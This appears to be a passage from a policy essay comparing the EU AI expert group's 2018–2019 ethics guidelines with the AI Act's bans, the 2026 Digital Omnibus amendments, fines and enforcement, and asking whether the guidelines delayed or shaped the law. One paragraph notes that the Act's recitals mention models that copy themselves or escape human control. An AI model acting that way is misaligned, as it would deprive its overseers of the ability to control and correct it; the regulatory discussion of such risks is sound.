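| Concern | First published wording, December 2018 | Wording of April 2019 | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | "Strong concerns" unless law or core values clearly warrant it. The default assumption is no consent | Existing law must clearly warrant it | Partly banned: live identification by police in public places, with three exceptions |
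| Covert AI | A human "always has to know" whether the other party is a machine | People should always know when they interact directly with a machine | Legal, but with a duty to disclose since 2 August 2026 |
| Citizen scoring | Endangers freedom and autonomy, "especially" if disproportionate. A separate passage on rights has "never" | Needs a clear justification and must be proportionate and fair | Banned since 2 February 2025 for governments and companies, if it leads to unrelated or disproportionate harm |
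| Lethal autonomous weapons | Humans must remain responsible for all casualties. Support for Parliament's resolution | Support for Parliament's resolution | Outside the Act |
| Long-term risks | Names three developments and asks for research | Asks for regular assessment and names examples in a footnote | No ban. Makers of the largest models must assess and reduce systemic risks |

The duty to disclose is in Article 50 of the Act. A company that offers a chatbot must design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the first interaction at the latest, unless this is obvious. The law is stricter than both versions of the AI HLEG's guidelines, under which it was enough to let people ask. But it exempts systems that police may lawfully use to detect or investigate crime, which the guidelines did not, so a police bot that poses as a buyer of stolen goods need not identify itself. The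 Commission has since drafted guidelines on these duties, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU law leaves national security to each member state, so a red line in the 2019 guidelines could hardly have changed this. The exclusion also weakens the other bans, because an intelligence service that identifies faces in a crowd for national security is outside the Act. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) still lists the lack of appropriate regulatory frameworks among the problems with autonomous weapons.

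Legislators took up only part of one of the long-term risks. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, mention models that copy themselves or escape human control, and the Code of Practice makes loss of control one of its four mandatory risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. It does not mention artificial consciousness or artificial moral agents, the two dangers that most interested the philosophers in the group.

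### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It kept the eight prohibitions and added two, which have applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

One ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The other covers systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An exception for consent would give operators an easy way around a ban on citizen scoring, but it doesn't weaken this ban, because the wrong is the lack of consent. The five requirements also make it difficult for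 operators to bury consent in the terms of service.

Legislators added the ban on these "nudifier" systems to the Commission's November 2025 proposal after users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people around the turn of the year. The ban came about eleven months after that scandal. Amending an existing law is much quicker than passing a new one, but the case still shows how fast the EU can prohibit a practice when the harm is obvious and hardly anyone wants to defend it.

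The delays matter most for biometric identification. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028. Stand-alone high-risk systems, which include most remote biometric identification that the Act does not ban, now have until 2 December 2027. The shopping centre's duties under the Act therefore start then, as does the rule that police need approval to search recorded footage for a suspect.

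The duty to disclose was mostly unaffected and took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned (Morais Leitão's *European Parliament approves Digital Omnibus package on AI* (2026)). Older systems that generate text, images or sound had until 2 December to mark their output in a machine-readable form (Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026)).

### Fines and enforcement

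A company that uses a prohibited system risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €140 million. The lower figure applies to small firms, so a start-up with a turnover of €1 million could pay at most €70,000.

Public authorities that break the bans may face no fine, because the Act lets each member state decide how far its own authorities can be fined. These are the bodies most likely to score citizens or scan crowds. The bans still bind them, and people can ask a national court to stop an illegal system.

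Fines have been possible only since 2 August 2025, six months after the bans took effect. National regulators do most of the enforcement, and many governments missed the deadline for naming them. Some regulators began with guidance. The Dutch data protection authority asked for views on how to interpret the ban on emotion recognition, and EPIC argued in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act* that such systems should be illegal everywhere, not just in workplaces and schools.

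No fine under Article 5 appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The lack of reported fines does not show that everyone complies or that regulators are idle, since regulators can persuade a company to withdraw a product without publicity. The enforcement reported that year concerned the separate rules for large models, which became enforceable in August (Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026)).

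A dispute in Hungary shows where the ban is hard to apply. In March 2025 its parliament allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, including Pride marches. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke Article 5, and the Commission said it was examining the law. Attending a banned march is not one of the serious crimes for which police may use live identification. But the ban does not apply if officers take photographs and match them later, so the case depends largely on how quickly police match the images.

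### Did the guidelines delay the law?

On the less charitable reading, the Commission used the guidelines to put off legislation. Almost 70 months passed between their publication and the date the first bans took effect. The Commission took just over 24 months to propose a law, negotiations and formal adoption took another 39, and a grace period took the last six.

The guidelines can hardly account for the 39 months of negotiation, because the bill had already been proposed by then. EU laws are often slow, and the General Data Protection Regulation took more than six years from proposal to application. So the guidelines could have delayed the law by about two years at most, and probably by much less. The old Commission was unlikely to start on a major new law in spring 2019 whatever its experts wrote, because the European Parliament had elections that May and the Commission was about to leave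 office. The pandemic began soon after the new Commission took over.

There is some evidence that the wait for legislation was deliberate. Smuha praised the trial of the assessment list, which ran until December 2019, as an alternative to "rushing into a regulatory process". But von der Leyen promised legislation only three months after the guidelines appeared, while the trial was still running, so any plan to use the guidelines to keep a law off the agenda failed almost immediately. Metzinger had predicted in April 2019 that only the new Commission could realistically draw convincing red lines, and it did propose bans on scoring and police face recognition.

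The delay still mattered to anyone a company or city scored in the meantime. But even if the guidelines had kept their red lines, those people could have quoted them without any right to enforce them, because the guidelines were voluntary.

### Did they prepare it?

On its page about the AI HLEG, the European Commission gives a more flattering account, describing the group's work as central to its approach to AI and stating that the seven requirements are guiding its legislation. The Commission appointed the group, so it has an interest in this version, but there is some support for it in the legislation. In the memorandum accompanying the 2021 proposal, the Commission said it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the group's guidelines. Legislators also referred to the guidelines in the Act's recitals, listing the seven principles but not the critical concerns.

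There is therefore good evidence that the group's work on the requirements contributed to the law, but much weaker evidence that its work on the prohibitions did. The European Parliament (2020) also cites the guidelines in a report on AI ethics, but in a long list of references, which shows only that the drafters knew about the guidelines.

The wording of the guidelines also poorly predicts what became illegal. Between December 2018 and April 2019, the AI HLEG removed its flat prohibition on government scoring, yet the law now comes closest to a red line on scoring. The group strengthened its rules on covert AI, but the law requires disclosure rather than banning it. Five subjects are too few for a statistical test, but legislators clearly did not just copy the experts' order of severity.

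The June 2019 Recommendations fit the law better. They called for a ban on mass scoring, a requirement that AI systems identify themselves and a risk-based approach to regulation, and the Act has all three. The Recommendations came almost two years before the proposal, so they could have influenced it, but each idea also had other sources. In 2018, the Public Voice coalition called for a ban on general-purpose scores, and California passed a law against bots that deceive consumers and voters. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed a detailed scheme of risk levels in October 2019.

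Dates can rule out some causes, such as the guidelines delaying a bill that already existed, but they cannot show which of several earlier proposals the Commission's lawyers consulted when they wrote Article 5. A researcher would need the Commission's internal drafts and its departments' comments from 2020 and early 2021 to find that out. Those papers could also show whether anyone argued against a ban on the grounds that the Commission's own experts had declined to include one in their guidelines, which is the most direct way the missing red lines could have affected the law.
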